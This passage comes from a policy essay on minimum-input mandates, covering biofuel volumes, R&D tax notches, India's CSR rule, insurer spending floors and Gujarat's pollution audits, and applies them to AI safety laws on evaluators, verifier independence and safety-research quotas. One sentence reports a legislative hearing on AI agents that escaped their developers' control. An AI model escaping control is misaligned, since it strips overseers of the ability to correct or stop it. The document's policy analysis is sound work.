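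EPA responded by signalling that it would reduce future volumes. Lade, Lin Lawell and Smith (2018), in *Policy Shocks and Market-Based Regulations*, studied three such signals in 2013: a statement in an August rule, a leaked draft in October and a formal proposal in November. They measured how far credit prices moved each time beyond what changes in crop and energy prices would explain. The largest shock reduced the value of the industry's 2013 obligation by nearly $7 billion. Among biofuel companies, the losses fell mainly on those making advanced fuels, which the mandate would need most in later years.

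That is good evidence that a revision can hurt the companies that believed the original number. But an event study measures the market's reaction over a few days, so it doesn't show how much investment those companies abandoned.

### Putting a ceiling on the price

A regulator can limit the cost of setting a mandate too high by selling credits itself at a fixed price. Suppose the mandate is 11%, and biofuel costs refiners 20 cents a gallon more than petrol until it reaches 10% of sales, and $3 more after that. A refiner that meets the mandate by blending its own biofuel pays an extra $5 for every 100 gallons it sells (10 × $0.20 + 1 × $3). If the regulator sells credits for $1, the refiner can blend 10 gallons and buy one credit in place of the eleventh, which lowers the extra cost to $3.

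The ceiling matters more to refiners that buy all their credits. The cost of the last gallon sets the market price, so without a ceiling all 11 credits cost $3 each, or $33 in total. With the ceiling they cost $11. Much of the $22 difference would have gone to companies whose biofuel was cheap to supply anyway. The drawback is that nobody blends the eleventh gallon.

*Mandating Green*, a study of the American fuel market based on a model, finds that a well-chosen mandate brings only modest economic gains on its own, but substantially larger ones when combined with a well-chosen ceiling on the credit price. This holds for both share mandates and intensity standards. Giving a favoured fuel extra credits per gallon, which also loosens the mandate, brings only modest gains. These results are for the best possible mandate and ceiling, and a regulator that set the ceiling too low would mostly be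 collecting a tax.

The Renewable Fuel Standard has a buy-out for cellulosic fuel only. In years when EPA cuts the cellulosic volume, it must offer waiver credits at the higher of 25 cents a gallon or the amount by which $3 exceeds the wholesale price of petrol, with both figures adjusted for inflation. EPA offers no credits for 2026 or 2027 because it set those volumes without a waiver. Refiners could use the buy-out for those years only if EPA later conceded that its forecast was too high. A legislature could avoid this problem by offering a buy-out every year at a price it announces in advance.

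### Whether more biofuel meant lower emissions

Good revisions also require evidence about the mandate's effects. Lark and colleagues (2022), in *Environmental Outcomes of the US Renewable Fuel Standard*, compared the 2007 expansion with keeping ethanol at the level the 2005 law required. They estimated that from 2008 to 2016 the expansion raised corn prices by 30% and increased American cropland by 2.1 million hectares, or 2.4%. After adding the emissions from that change in land use, they concluded that corn ethanol was no better for the climate than petrol and probably at least 24% worse.

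A group led by Farzad Taheripour of Purdue University argued that Lark and colleagues had counted some fertiliser emissions twice and overstated the carbon that soil loses when farmers plough it, since much of the land had been farmed before. The land's history matters a great deal to the estimate, because grassland left alone for decades holds more carbon than a field that farmers stopped planting recently. Lark and colleagues defended their estimate.

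EPA hasn't settled the matter. For its 2026 and 2027 volumes, it published three estimates of the average yearly change in emissions through 2055, compared with no programme: an increase of 1 million tonnes, a decrease of 17 million and a decrease of 31 million. The increase is small, but the estimates leave open whether the mandate does much for the climate. EPA also acknowledges that the benefits it can express in money are smaller than the costs. It expects the volumes to add about 22 cents to the price of a gallon of diesel in 2027.

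Part of the difficulty is working out what would have happened without the mandate. IFP takes an estimate that each billion gallons of mandated ethanol raises corn prices by 2 to 3%, multiplies it by 15, and gets 30 to 45%. This assumes the mandate is responsible for all the ethanol. EPA finds that refiners would blend ethanol at 10% anyway, because it is cheap and raises the fuel's octane rating. If so, the mandate adds little ethanol today, and most of ethanol's benefits and harms can't be attributed to it.

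### Paying twice for the same fuel

California's Low Carbon Fuel Standard raises the same question, because a gallon of renewable diesel sold in the state earns both federal and state credits. If the federal mandate would have brought the gallon to market anyway, the state credit only affects where it is sold. California drivers then help pay for a federal obligation on refiners nationwide.

Breakthrough Journal's *Paying Extra for Biofuels, Twice*, which argues for reform, estimates how much of the fuel California credits is additional to what the federal mandate requires. In 2024 the state gave credits for more than 2.5 billion gallons of bio-based diesel, but national use exceeded the federal requirement by only about 1.6 billion gallons, so at most about 60% of the credited fuel could have been additional. The article estimates that almost none of the ethanol was additional, because the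 blend wall limits how much drivers can use, whatever the subsidy.

These figures measure California's effect with the federal mandate in place. When EPA estimates the effect of the federal programme, it does the reverse, assuming that California's programme would continue and that some diesel substitutes would sell there without federal credits. Both methods therefore leave out fuel that either programme could support alone. The 60% figure is a reasonable upper limit on what California adds to existing federal policy, but it can't be used to predict what would happen to biofuel if Congress repealed the mandate.

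Breakthrough Journal proposes that California stop giving credits for fuel that refiners need to meet the federal mandate, or cap the credits such fuel can earn. AI laws could overlap in the same way. If Congress and California each required 60 days of independent testing, one set of tests might satisfy both, so the second law would add no testing. Counting the same tests toward both laws could sensibly avoid duplication, but the drafter of the second law should decide deliberately whether to allow it.

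### Who may change the number

EPA now sets the volumes in coordination with the Departments of Energy and Agriculture. It must consider the environment, energy security, likely production, infrastructure, costs to consumers, jobs and food prices, among other things. The law gives these factors no weights, and the courts have let EPA balance them as it sees fit.

As a result, a new administration can reach a different number without any change in the law. EPA emphasised reductions in greenhouse gases in the 2023 rule, but in the 2026 rule it put less weight on climate and more on energy security, jobs and rural development. EPA also changed how it calculates the volume of advanced fuels other than cellulosic. It used to ask how much raw material was available without taking it from other uses or other countries. Now it starts from the capacity of American plants and assumes they run at 90%.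 According to Rigzone, EPA expects that production and use of biodiesel and renewable diesel will have to rise by more than 60% from 2025 levels. A legislature that cares most about one result should rank it first, or require the regulator to calculate the number in a particular way.

EPA has also missed its deadlines. It had to set the 2026 volumes by October 2024 and the 2027 volumes by October 2025, but it published both in April 2026. Courts have allowed late and even retroactive volumes if EPA considers and reduces the hardship to refiners. The old volumes don't carry over when EPA misses a deadline, so refiners can begin a year without knowing what they owe. A default would solve this, such as applying the previous year's percentage until the regulator replaces it.

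EPA may already have to change the April figures. It had expected exemptions for small refineries to remove 990 million credits from the 2025 requirement, but Law360's *EPA Grants 29 Small Refiners Renewable Fuel Exemptions* puts the actual amount at nearly 1.8 billion gallons. In October EPA proposed adding the difference to the 2026 and 2027 volumes (Cindy Zimmerman, *EPA Proposes Full SRE Volume Reallocation*, 2026). On 4 December fuel retailers were still asking it to finalize the change, according to EconoTimes' *Fuel Retailers Urge EPA To Finalize 770 Million-RIN Biofuel Plan* (2026). EPA could add all 770 million credits to 2027 or spread them over both years. Spreading them would raise the 2026 obligation when that year was almost over.

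### Qualified evaluators

People who can test frontier models competently and independently are the AI input most likely to run short in this way. California's November recommendations include independent testing throughout training and deployment. A legislature could turn that into a number, such as evaluators per developer. It would first need to know how many evaluators there are, which depends on who qualifies. California's criteria for certifying independent verifiers aren't due until May 2027, so the state has no official standard for counting them yet.

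Suppose there are 200 qualified evaluators today and training programmes increase the number by 30% a year. The table uses invented figures to compare two ways of setting the requirement.

| Year | Evaluators available | Fixed schedule that doubles | 90% of last year's supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 200 | – |
| 2 | 260 | 400 | 180 |
| 3 | 338 | 800 | 234 |
| 4 | 439 | 1,600 | 304 |

The fixed schedule becomes impossible to meet in the second year, and by the fourth it requires more than three times as many people as exist. The formula can be met unless supply falls by more than 10% in a year. But it gives developers little reason to pay for training, because it doesn't require more people than are already available. A legislature that wanted faster growth could fund training directly and keep the formula for testing.

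The fixed schedule would raise evaluators' pay, which should eventually attract more people. In the short run, developers would mostly hire from universities, government institutes and each other's safety teams. Counting evaluators would show this as progress even though some of them had only changed jobs. A better estimate of what the mandate added would leave those people out, as EPA's old method for advanced fuels left out material taken from other uses.

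Evaluation may face a limit like the blend wall, because testers need access to the model, computing power, and company staff who can answer questions. If a developer can support only ten evaluators at a time, a law requiring thirty will leave twenty waiting. The regulator should therefore measure how much testing developers can accommodate, as EPA now counts vehicles as well as gas producers, and could require developers to provide more access before it raises the number.

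Banking and trading credits works better for fuel than for evaluation. A gallon blended last year has replaced roughly as much petrol as one blended today, but last year's tests may reveal little about a model released this year. Extra testing by one company also doesn't find faults in another company's model. Credits would make more sense for work that every developer can use, such as building a public set of tests.

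A buy-out needs similar limits. If the aim is to increase the supply of evaluators, a developer that can't find enough could pay a fixed sum for each missing evaluator-day, and the state could spend the money on training. The sum should be higher than the normal cost of an evaluator-day, or developers will pay it even when evaluators are available. If the aim is to catch a dangerous fault before release, the payment would leave the model untested, so it would be better to delay the release until the model is tested.

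Waiting costs developers money, so a regulator facing a shortage of evaluators would come under pressure to find more quickly. It could increase the supply on paper by lowering the qualification. The legislature should therefore let the regulator reduce the required number when supply falls short, provided it publishes a reason and sets an end date, but should keep that power separate from the power to change who counts as qualified.

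## Defining what counts and checking it

When a law counts an input, companies have a reason to produce more of it and less of what the law leaves out. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom explained why in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), using the case of an employee with several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If the employer pays for the measured tasks, the employee puts more effort into them, and less into the unmeasured ones if the tasks compete for the same time. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't measure.

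Holmström and Milgrom concluded that the harder the neglected work is to measure, the weaker the reward for the measured work should be. A fixed salary can even be best, as long as employees put some effort into every task without a bonus.

A penalty for missing a legal minimum works much like a bonus for reaching it. Suppose a developer's safety team has 100 weeks of working time and spends half running tests and half investigating odd results from them. Finding faults takes both, so assume the number found is proportional to the product of the two amounts, which is 50 × 50 = 2,500. A law then requires 70 weeks of testing. The regulator sees 70 weeks whether or not the company expands the team, but the number of faults found differs. If the team stays the same size, it has only 30 weeks left for investigation, so the product falls to 2,100 and the team finds 16% fewer faults than before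 the law. If the company hires people for the extra 20 weeks, the product rises to 3,500 and the team finds 40% more.

### Research spending in China

China's InnoCom programme gives firms a tax cut if they report enough research. It is voluntary, but it sets a threshold similar to a mandate's. Qualifying firms pay 15% tax on their profits instead of the standard rate, which was 33% before a 2008 reform and 25% after it. Since the reform, firms with sales below 50 million yuan have had to spend at least 6% of sales on research and development to qualify. The minimum is 4% for sales between 50 and 200 million yuan, and 3% above that.

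A firm just short of the threshold has two ways to cross it. The table shows a hypothetical firm with sales of 300 million yuan that spends 7.5 million on research and needs to report 9 million. The table's figures are in millions of yuan.

| | Taxable profit | Tax | Profit after tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay below the threshold | 30.0 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Do 1.5 million more research | 28.5 | 4.3 | 24.2 |
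| Relabel 1.5 million of other spending | 30.0 | 4.5 | 25.5 |

The extra research pays for itself even if it produces no discoveries. But the firm gains more by relabelling, unless it expects the research to earn at least 1.3 million after tax or fears getting caught.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, used tax records for about 300,000 manufacturers a year from 2008 to 2011. Firms clustered just above the threshold for their own size but not at the thresholds for other sizes. Large foreign-owned firms, which already had low tax rates before 2008, began to cluster only after the reform removed that advantage. Both patterns make it very likely that the tax cut caused the clustering.

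To estimate the size of the response, Chen and colleagues used firms far from each threshold to work out how many firms would have reported each level of research without the programme, then compared that with the actual number. In 2011, the programme raised reported research by about 25% among large firms near the threshold, 17% among medium ones and 10% among small ones. Many firms that could have joined didn't, including about half of the large ones, partly because the programme had other requirements.

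Some of the increase was other spending relabelled as research. Chinese firms record research under administrative expenses, along with office salaries and business travel. At the threshold, the other administrative expenses dropped sharply. Among large firms, the drop was 0.8% of sales, or about a quarter of the research they had to report. Using a model of how firms choose between research and relabelling, Chen and colleagues estimated that 24.2% of reported research was relabelled on average. If firms had no reason to relabel without the tax cut, relabelling made up a larger share of the increase than of the total.

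The estimate has some weaknesses. Other administrative expenses would also fall if a firm really cut travel to pay for research, or if it started counting research it used to leave out. Firms also chose whether to join, so those just above the threshold may differ from those just below it in ways that affect their spending.

Firms relabelled expenses as research where nobody else held a conflicting record. Chen and colleagues found no sign that firms understated their sales to raise research spending as a share of sales. Chinese tax officials hold records of the invoices between a firm and its business partners, which makes sales hard to hide and expenses hard to invent. But those invoices can't show whether a manager's salary was for administration or research. The programme also required firms to earn 60% of their sales from "high-tech" products, but firms could easily influence which products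 counted.

Checking can make relabelling less attractive. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, an ordinary tax credit on each yuan of research worked better when firms had little incentive to relabel. Where relabelling was a problem, an all-or-nothing threshold could work better, because fewer firms claimed the benefit and auditors could examine each claim more closely. But a lower threshold or a bigger tax cut attracted less productive firms with more reason to relabel.

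### India's 2% rule

India's Companies Act of 2013 contains a share mandate. Firms above any one of three size limits must spend at least 2% of their average profit over the previous three years on social causes such as education, health and poverty relief, or explain why they didn't. Firms usually fall under the rule because their yearly net profit reaches 50 million rupees, or about $770,000. The rule first applied to the financial year that ended in March 2015.

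*The Impact of Mandated Corporate Social Responsibility* (Dharmapala and Khanna, 2016) compared nearly 4,000 covered and uncovered firms before and after the rule began. The share of firms reporting any social spending rose by about 33 percentage points more among covered firms than among uncovered ones. Some of this could be better reporting, because most firms didn't have to disclose such spending before 2015 and the study treated missing figures as zero. But spending also rose when the analysis included only firms that had reported a figure.

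Spending by the largest companies is clearer because India's securities regulator had already made them disclose it. Dharmapala and Khanna found complete figures for 55 of the top 100.

| | Share of profit, 2014 | Share of profit, 2015 | Total, 2014 (billion rupees) | Total, 2015 (billion rupees) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45 firms that began below 2% | 0.8% | 1.5% | 14.1 | 22.6 |
| 10 firms that began at or above 2% | 2.7% | 2.2% | 16.4 | 13.0 |

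The firms that began below the minimum added 8.5 billion rupees, while those that began at or above it cut 3.4 billion, offsetting 40% of the gain. By 2015 many firms were spending almost exactly 2%.

Firms with unusually high or low spending in one year often move back towards the average in the next, even when no law changes. Dharmapala and Khanna tested for this. Typical spending in 2014 was about 1% of profit, so firms spending between 1% and 2% should have cut their spending if they were only returning to the average. Instead, they raised it by about 0.4 percentage points. The evidence is still thin, since it covers ten high-spending firms over one year, and there was no comparison group because the rule applied to every large company.

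Generous firms may have cut their spending because it no longer made them stand out as much. If a firm gives 4% while its rivals give nothing, customers can see the difference. Once the rivals give 2%, the firm might have to give much more to look equally generous, and it may decide that this isn't worth the money. Managers may also have treated the figure in the law as the right amount. An AI developer that spends heavily on safety partly for its reputation could cut back for either reason if the law set a minimum below what it already spends.

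Dharmapala and Khanna also found that the share of firms that advertised at all fell among covered firms relative to uncovered ones. Social spending brings good publicity, so firms may have paid for it partly out of their advertising budgets. The charities got real money, so this wouldn't be relabelling, but the net cost to the firms would be lower than their recorded social spending.

The mandate seems to have cost firms more than the required spending. When news of the plan broke in August 2010, the value of firms above the profit limit fell by 2.6 to 3.3% compared with firms below it. Spending the required 2% of profits every year should reduce a firm's value by about 2%. Dharmapala and Khanna roughly estimate that compliance and disclosure, along with any damage to the reputation of firms that spent nothing, accounted for about one percentage point of the fall.

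### The minimum share for health insurers

A firm can also meet a spending rule without relabelling anything and still not produce the result the legislature wanted. Since 2011, American health insurers have had to spend at least 80% of their premiums on medical claims for policies sold to individuals and small employers, and at least 85% for policies sold to large employers. An insurer that spends less must refund the difference to its customers. The rule comes from a section of the Affordable Care Act titled "Bringing Down the Cost of Health Coverage".

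Suppose an insurer collects $100 in premiums, pays $80 in claims and has $15 of other costs, which leaves $5 of profit. It could reduce claims to $75 by bargaining harder with hospitals. That would double its profit to $10 without the rule, but under the rule it must refund the $5 it saved, so its profit stays at $5. An insurer with claims below the minimum can comply by lowering its premiums, but it can also let its claims rise.

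In *Regulating Markups in U.S. Health Insurance* (2018), Cicala, Lieber and Marone studied 184 insurers in the individual market from 2005 to 2013. They compared insurers that had usually been below the minimum before the law with those that had already met it or were exempt. The first group had spent an average of 71% of premiums on claims. Under the rule, that share rose by about 7 percentage points relative to the comparison group, close to the average increase needed to reach the minimum.

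Almost all of the change came from higher claims. Claims per customer rose by about 7% on average over the three years, and by about 11% by 2013. Premiums may have fallen slightly in the first year but showed no clear lasting reduction. In the market for employers' policies, claims rose by about 2%, though this estimate is imprecise.

Relabelling can't explain these results. An insurer that recorded office costs as medical claims would show lower office costs. Office costs did seem to fall, but by much less than claims rose. The insurers were paying more to doctors and hospitals. Cicala and colleagues don't conclude that the extra spending was wasteful, since some customers may have received better coverage or more care. Hospitals may also have charged more for the same care.

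Other parts of the health law took effect at about the same time, including a right for young adults to stay on their parents' insurance until 26. These could have affected the two groups of insurers differently. The comparison also misses any effect the rule had on all insurers equally.

The federal agency that runs the programme cited the refunds and the higher spending shares as signs of success. It calculated customers' savings by working out how much higher premiums would have been with current claims and the old spending shares. That method takes current claims as given, even though the rule itself seems to have raised them.

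AI developers would face the same incentive under a law that required a minimum amount of spending on testing. If a developer has to spend $100 million and its engineers find a way to run the same tests for $60 million, it must spend the other $40 million on something else that counts. This is good for safety if there are more useful tests to run. If there aren't, the developer gains nothing from cheaper testing, so it has little reason to look for it.

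### More inspections in Gujarat

Governments also set minimum amounts of work for their own inspectors. The pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat has a prescribed minimum number of inspections for each industrial plant, but many plants received fewer. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with the regulator that raised inspections to the minimum at a randomly chosen group of plants. Teams of an environmental engineer and a scientist carried out the inspections, according to J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials. The chosen plants received more than twice as many inspections as the others.

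Inspectors cited plants in the treatment group for violations more than twice as often as plants in the comparison group, which would count as a success in a regulator's annual report. But they found no more of the extreme polluters, whose emissions are at least five times the legal limit. Plants in the treatment group complied with the limits only slightly more often, and their average pollution didn't fall by a statistically significant amount.

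Duflo and colleagues blame poor targeting. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it inspected half of them less than once a year and visited the ones it expected to be dirtiest as many as ten times. The experiment assigned the added inspections at random, so many went to plants where the regulator had little reason to expect a serious problem. The regulator also reserved costly penalties mostly for extreme polluters, so another visit was unlikely to lead to one for a plant slightly over the limit.

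Duflo and colleagues modeled the decisions of plants and the regulator to separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of how the regulator assigned them. An earlier version of the work drew on records of about 10,000 interactions between plants and the regulator. In the later model, inspections assigned at the regulator's discretion reduced pollution three times as much as the same number assigned at random.

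This doesn't show that inspections are useless, because the experiment measured the effect of adding random visits to the regulator's existing targeted ones, which may have prevented a lot of pollution. Duflo and colleagues also found that the regulator had poor information about which plants were dirty, and that better monitoring would reduce emissions. The threefold advantage comes from a model of one regulator in one state, and a regulator with worse information or corrupt officials might target badly.

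A law that required the same number of inspections for every AI model would have a similar weakness, because inspectors would spend as much time on a minor update as on a new model with unfamiliar abilities. The drafter could instead set a small minimum for every model and give the regulator a larger number of inspections to use where it suspects a problem.

### Who pays the auditor

An accurate check also depends on whether the person doing it can report bad news without losing work. Gujarat required many plants to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The plants chose and paid the auditors, so they could easily replace one who reported a violation.

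*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year test of a different arrangement. The sample was 473 plants, according to J-PAL's *Improving Third-Party Audits and Regulatory Compliance in India*. In the treatment group, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check the auditors' reports. In the second year, auditors could also earn more for accurate reports.

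Under the old arrangement, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit, although the true figures were usually higher. Auditors in the treatment group were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much readings vary between plants). The drop was modest, but the pollution limits hadn't changed; plants polluted less because the regulator was now more likely to learn their true emissions.

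The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much each one mattered. Random assignment and central payment removed the auditor's fear of losing a client, while the repeat measurements made it risky to invent a figure. A legislature that copied only the payment system might get a smaller effect. According to 3ie, an organisation that supports evaluations of this kind, the regulator responded to the findings by changing its rules to make audits independent.

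Counting audits is a poor way to judge whether a system of checking works, because Gujarat had plenty of audit reports before its reform and many were false. The two Gujarat experiments don't show exactly how a legislature should divide its budget between inspections and audits, since they tested different kinds of check.

Repeating an audit is harder for AI than for air pollution. A technician can put a second probe in a chimney, but a second tester of an AI model needs access to the same version, with the same safeguards and settings. A law that relies on repeat tests should require developers to keep the tested versions available.

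### California's verifiers

California has begun to set up a market for AI verifiers. EIN Presswire's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*, a press release from before the two bills became law, describes how their sponsors meant them to work together. State senator Jerry McNerney's SB 813 would create a commission of industry experts, academics and public officials to write voluntary safety standards. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's AB 1405 would create a registry of independent auditors, required to meet standards for ethical practice and financial independence. According to CalMatters, Governor Newsom has since moved up the start of both laws.

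A registry can keep out unqualified auditors, but a developer can still choose and pay whichever registered auditor it prefers. Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, described the consequences to a California Senate hearing in October 2026. He said auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships with the [AI] labs" because they want the labs to keep working with them.

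That pressure can exist without bribery or even a direct request. There are few frontier developers, so a verifier can't easily replace a client. A verifier with five equally important clients loses a fifth of its work if one leaves. It could also lose access to that client's models, which it needs to stay good at testing. Saurous, who works in the field, describes the same conflict of interest that Gujarat's auditors had. The statement is one person's account and doesn't show that any verifier has softened a finding.

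The November recommendations address the problem in two ways. The state would license verifiers and could revoke the licence of one that lost its independence or technical expertise. A verifier that tried to please a developer would then risk losing its licence, provided that the state could detect it. The report also recommends that the state consider assigning verifiers to developers itself. This would be much closer to the Gujarat experiment, but the report recommends only considering it, and a bill could easily leave it out.

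Random assignment would need limits. A verifier that specialises in cyberattacks may know little about biological weapons, and a newcomer might need months to learn how a company's systems work. The state could draw at random from the verifiers qualified for each test, and let each one stay with a developer for a fixed period, such as two years. Random assignment has no effect if only one verifier is qualified, so its benefits depend on how many the state manages to license.

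A third recommendation is for California to add a surcharge to the fees that developers pay to verifiers. The money would go to CalCompute, a public computing service intended to widen access to AI. This resembles Gujarat's central pool, but the developer would still pay the verifier directly. The surcharge would make verification a little more expensive. At a hypothetical rate of 5%, a $2 million audit would cost $2.1 million, and a developer that could choose how much verification to buy would have a reason to buy less.

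With a central pool, a developer's fee would not depend on how many tests it ordered. For example, the state could collect a fee in proportion to each developer's revenue and use it to pay whichever verifier it assigned. A verifier would then not lose income for reporting an unwelcome finding. The legislature would need to protect the money from budget cuts, since a state that controls verifiers' pay can weaken them by not paying.

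Even then, verifiers would have other reasons to stay on good terms with developers. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, calls on California to strengthen its system for evaluating and assessing AI. By the time it was published, two of its thirteen writers had moved, one to Anthropic and one to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, and one of its advisers had moved to OpenAI. Such moves are normal in a field where few people have the necessary expertise, but a tester who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to offend it, whoever pays for the test. A licence could require verifiers' staff to wait a year before joining a company they had assessed.

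### A drafter's checklist

If a bill requires developers to devote a minimum amount of staff time, money or compute to safety, its drafter should settle the following points before choosing the amount.

- **Unit.** A count of money gives companies no reason to find cheaper methods, and a count of hours gives them no reason to work faster. Where either would do, the drafter should choose the unit that somebody outside the company also records. An invoice from a cloud provider is harder to alter than a manager's description of what a researcher did all week. Such an invoice may not show what the compute was for, so a duty that depends on its purpose needs further records.

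- **Baseline.** If the amount depends on profit or research spending in a single year, a company can reduce its duty by moving spending into another year. India's three-year average makes this less useful. The drafter also has to decide what happens to companies already above the minimum. A rule that nobody may spend less than last year would stop them from falling back, but it would punish a company for any temporary increase. Publishing each company's actual figure would at least let the generous ones keep their reputation.

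- **Exclusions.** India doesn't count spending that a firm would have undertaken in the normal course of business, or spending that benefits its employees. An AI law could similarly exclude tests that a customer has already ordered and paid for. Deciding what counts as AI safety research is harder, because much of it also improves the product.

- **Additionality.** A regulator should look at the categories next to the one that counts. If a company reports 40 more safety researchers while its general testing team shrinks by 35, it may have added only five people. To make this comparison possible, the law could require figures for both categories from the three years before it took effect.

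- **Records.** The regulator should check what companies did and not only what they planned. Before the federal insurance rule, 29 American states had minimum shares of their own, but the states generally judged insurers on projected costs. In states with a minimum of at least 75% for individual policies, more than 40% of that coverage came from plans that missed it in 2010.

- **Auditor's paymaster.** The bill should say who chooses the auditor, who pays and who can dismiss it. It should also set aside money for repeating a sample of the audits. An annual audit duty that leaves all of these choices to the developer will produce a report every year, but not necessarily an honest one.

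- **Penalty.** Breaking the Indian rule costs a firm 10,000 rupees for the first day and 1,000 for each further day, or 374,000 rupees over a year, with the same fine for each officer at fault. A firm with an average profit of 5 billion rupees has to spend 100 million, so its own fine is less than 0.4% of what it would save by spending nothing. It can avoid even that with an acceptable explanation. Of 53 large firms with usable data, about a third spent the full 2% and almost all the others explained, often without much detail. An American insurer that falls short has to refund the entire difference, so it can't profit from the shortfall. An AI law could do the same by making a developer pay any missing amount into a public fund for safety testing. It should add a much larger penalty for false records, or companies will do better by relabelling than by admitting that they fell short.

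## Requiring a minimum share of research or compute for safety

California state senator Josh Becker's office announced the Frontier AI Safety Act on 20 October 2026. The bill would require major developers to dedicate a percentage of their research to safety, publish what they invest and undergo independent verification, KALW reported. Becker also hosted a two-day forum where AI experts discussed what safety research developers do now and what is missing.

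Becker argues that people don't always know why an AI model acts as it does, and he compares using one to boarding an aircraft with a 10% chance of crashing. Aviation regulators address the risk of crashes mostly through standards for the aircraft. The comparison therefore supports safety rules in general more than it supports a research quota.

### What Becker has announced

Several key details are not yet public. KALW gives no percentage, no definition of safety research and no threshold for a "major" developer. An official text with a bill number will follow only when Becker formally introduces the bill. It is also unclear whether the share would be measured in money, staff time or compute, though the duty to report "investments" suggests money.

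The bill can also be read as an attempt to slow AI development. Wolffe (2026), in *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules*, calls it a "pacing" bill. A minimum share for safety can slow development because a company that can't find more useful safety work to fund has to limit its other research. Under a 15% floor, it can spend at most $5.67 on other research for each dollar it spends on safety research, and under a floor of one third, at most $2. The state's November recommendations include a more direct way to slow development, a power to cap automated AI research.

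Becker's floor isn't among those recommendations. Governor Newsom said on 1 December that four lawmakers had drafted bills based on them, but he didn't name the lawmakers. Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days* reports that Newsom's administration has also drafted its own legislation, and that the proposals would require outside oversight of large developers and let the state order an emergency shutdown. Becker may therefore have to pass the floor separately or persuade colleagues to add it.

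Some of those colleagues are receptive to new AI laws in general. The Assembly held a hearing on 27 October about how SB 53 was working, where members questioned company executives about AI agents that had escaped their control. Leathley (2026) reports in *California lawmakers call for 'comprehensive' slate of AI safeguards and regulations* that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the hearing, promised a package of bills once the legislature returned. Members could keep that commitment to act on AI safety without voting for a research share.

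KALW reports no response from developers, but one developer, Anthropic, has published proposals that show what it would prefer. Common Dreams, in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), lists the main ideas in an outline for legislation that chief executive Dario Amodei released on 30 November. The list includes risk assessments before training, independent tests, evaluators inside the companies and safety thresholds that a company must meet before it goes further, but not a spending floor.

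Anthropic has also given members of Congress a draft federal bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Those areas don't include a minimum research share, but they might include the reporting and verification requirements in Becker's bill. If Congress overrode those requirements and left the percentage, California could hardly check whether developers met the minimum.

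### One third of the budget

Prominent AI researchers have asked for a minimum share since 2023. In *Managing Extreme AI Risks Amid Rapid Progress*, Bengio, Hinton, Yao and colleagues (2024) called on large technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. They wanted the money to go to problems such as making models honest, understanding how they work internally and testing them for dangerous abilities.

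The figure of one third is better read as a judgement that safety should get funding on a similar scale to the work that makes models more capable. It doesn't come from an estimate of how much research safety problems need. The third also includes ethical use, which covers far more than preventing catastrophes. A company could count research on biased hiring software towards it, and that work may be valuable, but it would do little to stop a model from attacking an outside network.

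Geoffrey Hinton, one of the three lead signatories, later applied the same fraction to computing power, telling CBS News in 2025 that companies should use about a third of theirs for safety research. If a company uses its compute mainly to serve customers, a third of the total could exceed everything it now uses for research.

### OpenAI's 20%

OpenAI had already made a voluntary promise of this kind. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it announced a new team to work out how people could control AI systems much more intelligent than themselves, and promised to dedicate to the effort, over four years, 20% of the compute it had "secured to date". OpenAI said this would be in addition to its existing work on the safety of products such as ChatGPT.

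People could read the pledge in very different ways, even though it sounds precise. In the table's invented example, a company has 100 units of compute a year when it makes such a pledge, and its compute then doubles every year.

| Year | Total compute | 20% of each year's total | 20% of the original amount, every year | 20% of the original amount, spread over four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 20 | 20 | 5 |
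| 2 | 200 | 40 | 20 | 5 |
| 3 | 400 | 80 | 20 | 5 |
| 4 | 800 | 160 | 20 | 5 |
| Sum | 1,500 | 300 | 80 | 20 |

The most generous reading gives the team 15 times as much compute as the least generous one. OpenAI's reference to compute secured "to date" rules out the most generous reading, which is probably what many people understood by 20%. Under the other two readings, the team would get 2.5% or about 0.6% of the company's compute in the fourth year.

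In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing anonymous sources familiar with the team, that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused the team's requests for more computing chips and that its allocation never came close to 20%. Jan Leike, who led the team with Ilya Sutskever, resigned that month and wrote publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI then dissolved the team. Leike's statement supports the sources' account of a shortage, but OpenAI published no records that would let an outsider work out the actual share.

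In August 2024, after US senators had asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, chief executive Sam Altman said the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the entire company. This version no longer tied the compute to one team or research problem, so OpenAI could meet it partly with work it already did on its products, which the original announcement had treated as separate. It also dropped the reference to a past date, which could make the commitment larger. Without a definition or a published total, outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI had strengthened or weakened its promise.

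A law could fix part of this by specifying the total against which the share is measured and the years it covers, requiring records and penalising a shortfall. Leike's team had no way to enforce the pledge. But if a legislature enacted "20% of compute for safety" without defining the terms, the same argument would arise in court.

### What developers spend now

Nobody has published comparable figures for how much frontier developers spend on safety. For its Hinton interview, CBS News asked AI companies how much of their compute went to safety research, and none gave a number. Bengio and colleagues cited an estimate that 1 to 3% of AI publications concern safety. That share can't be used to measure spending, because companies keep much of their research private and a paper may cost a thousand dollars or ten million.

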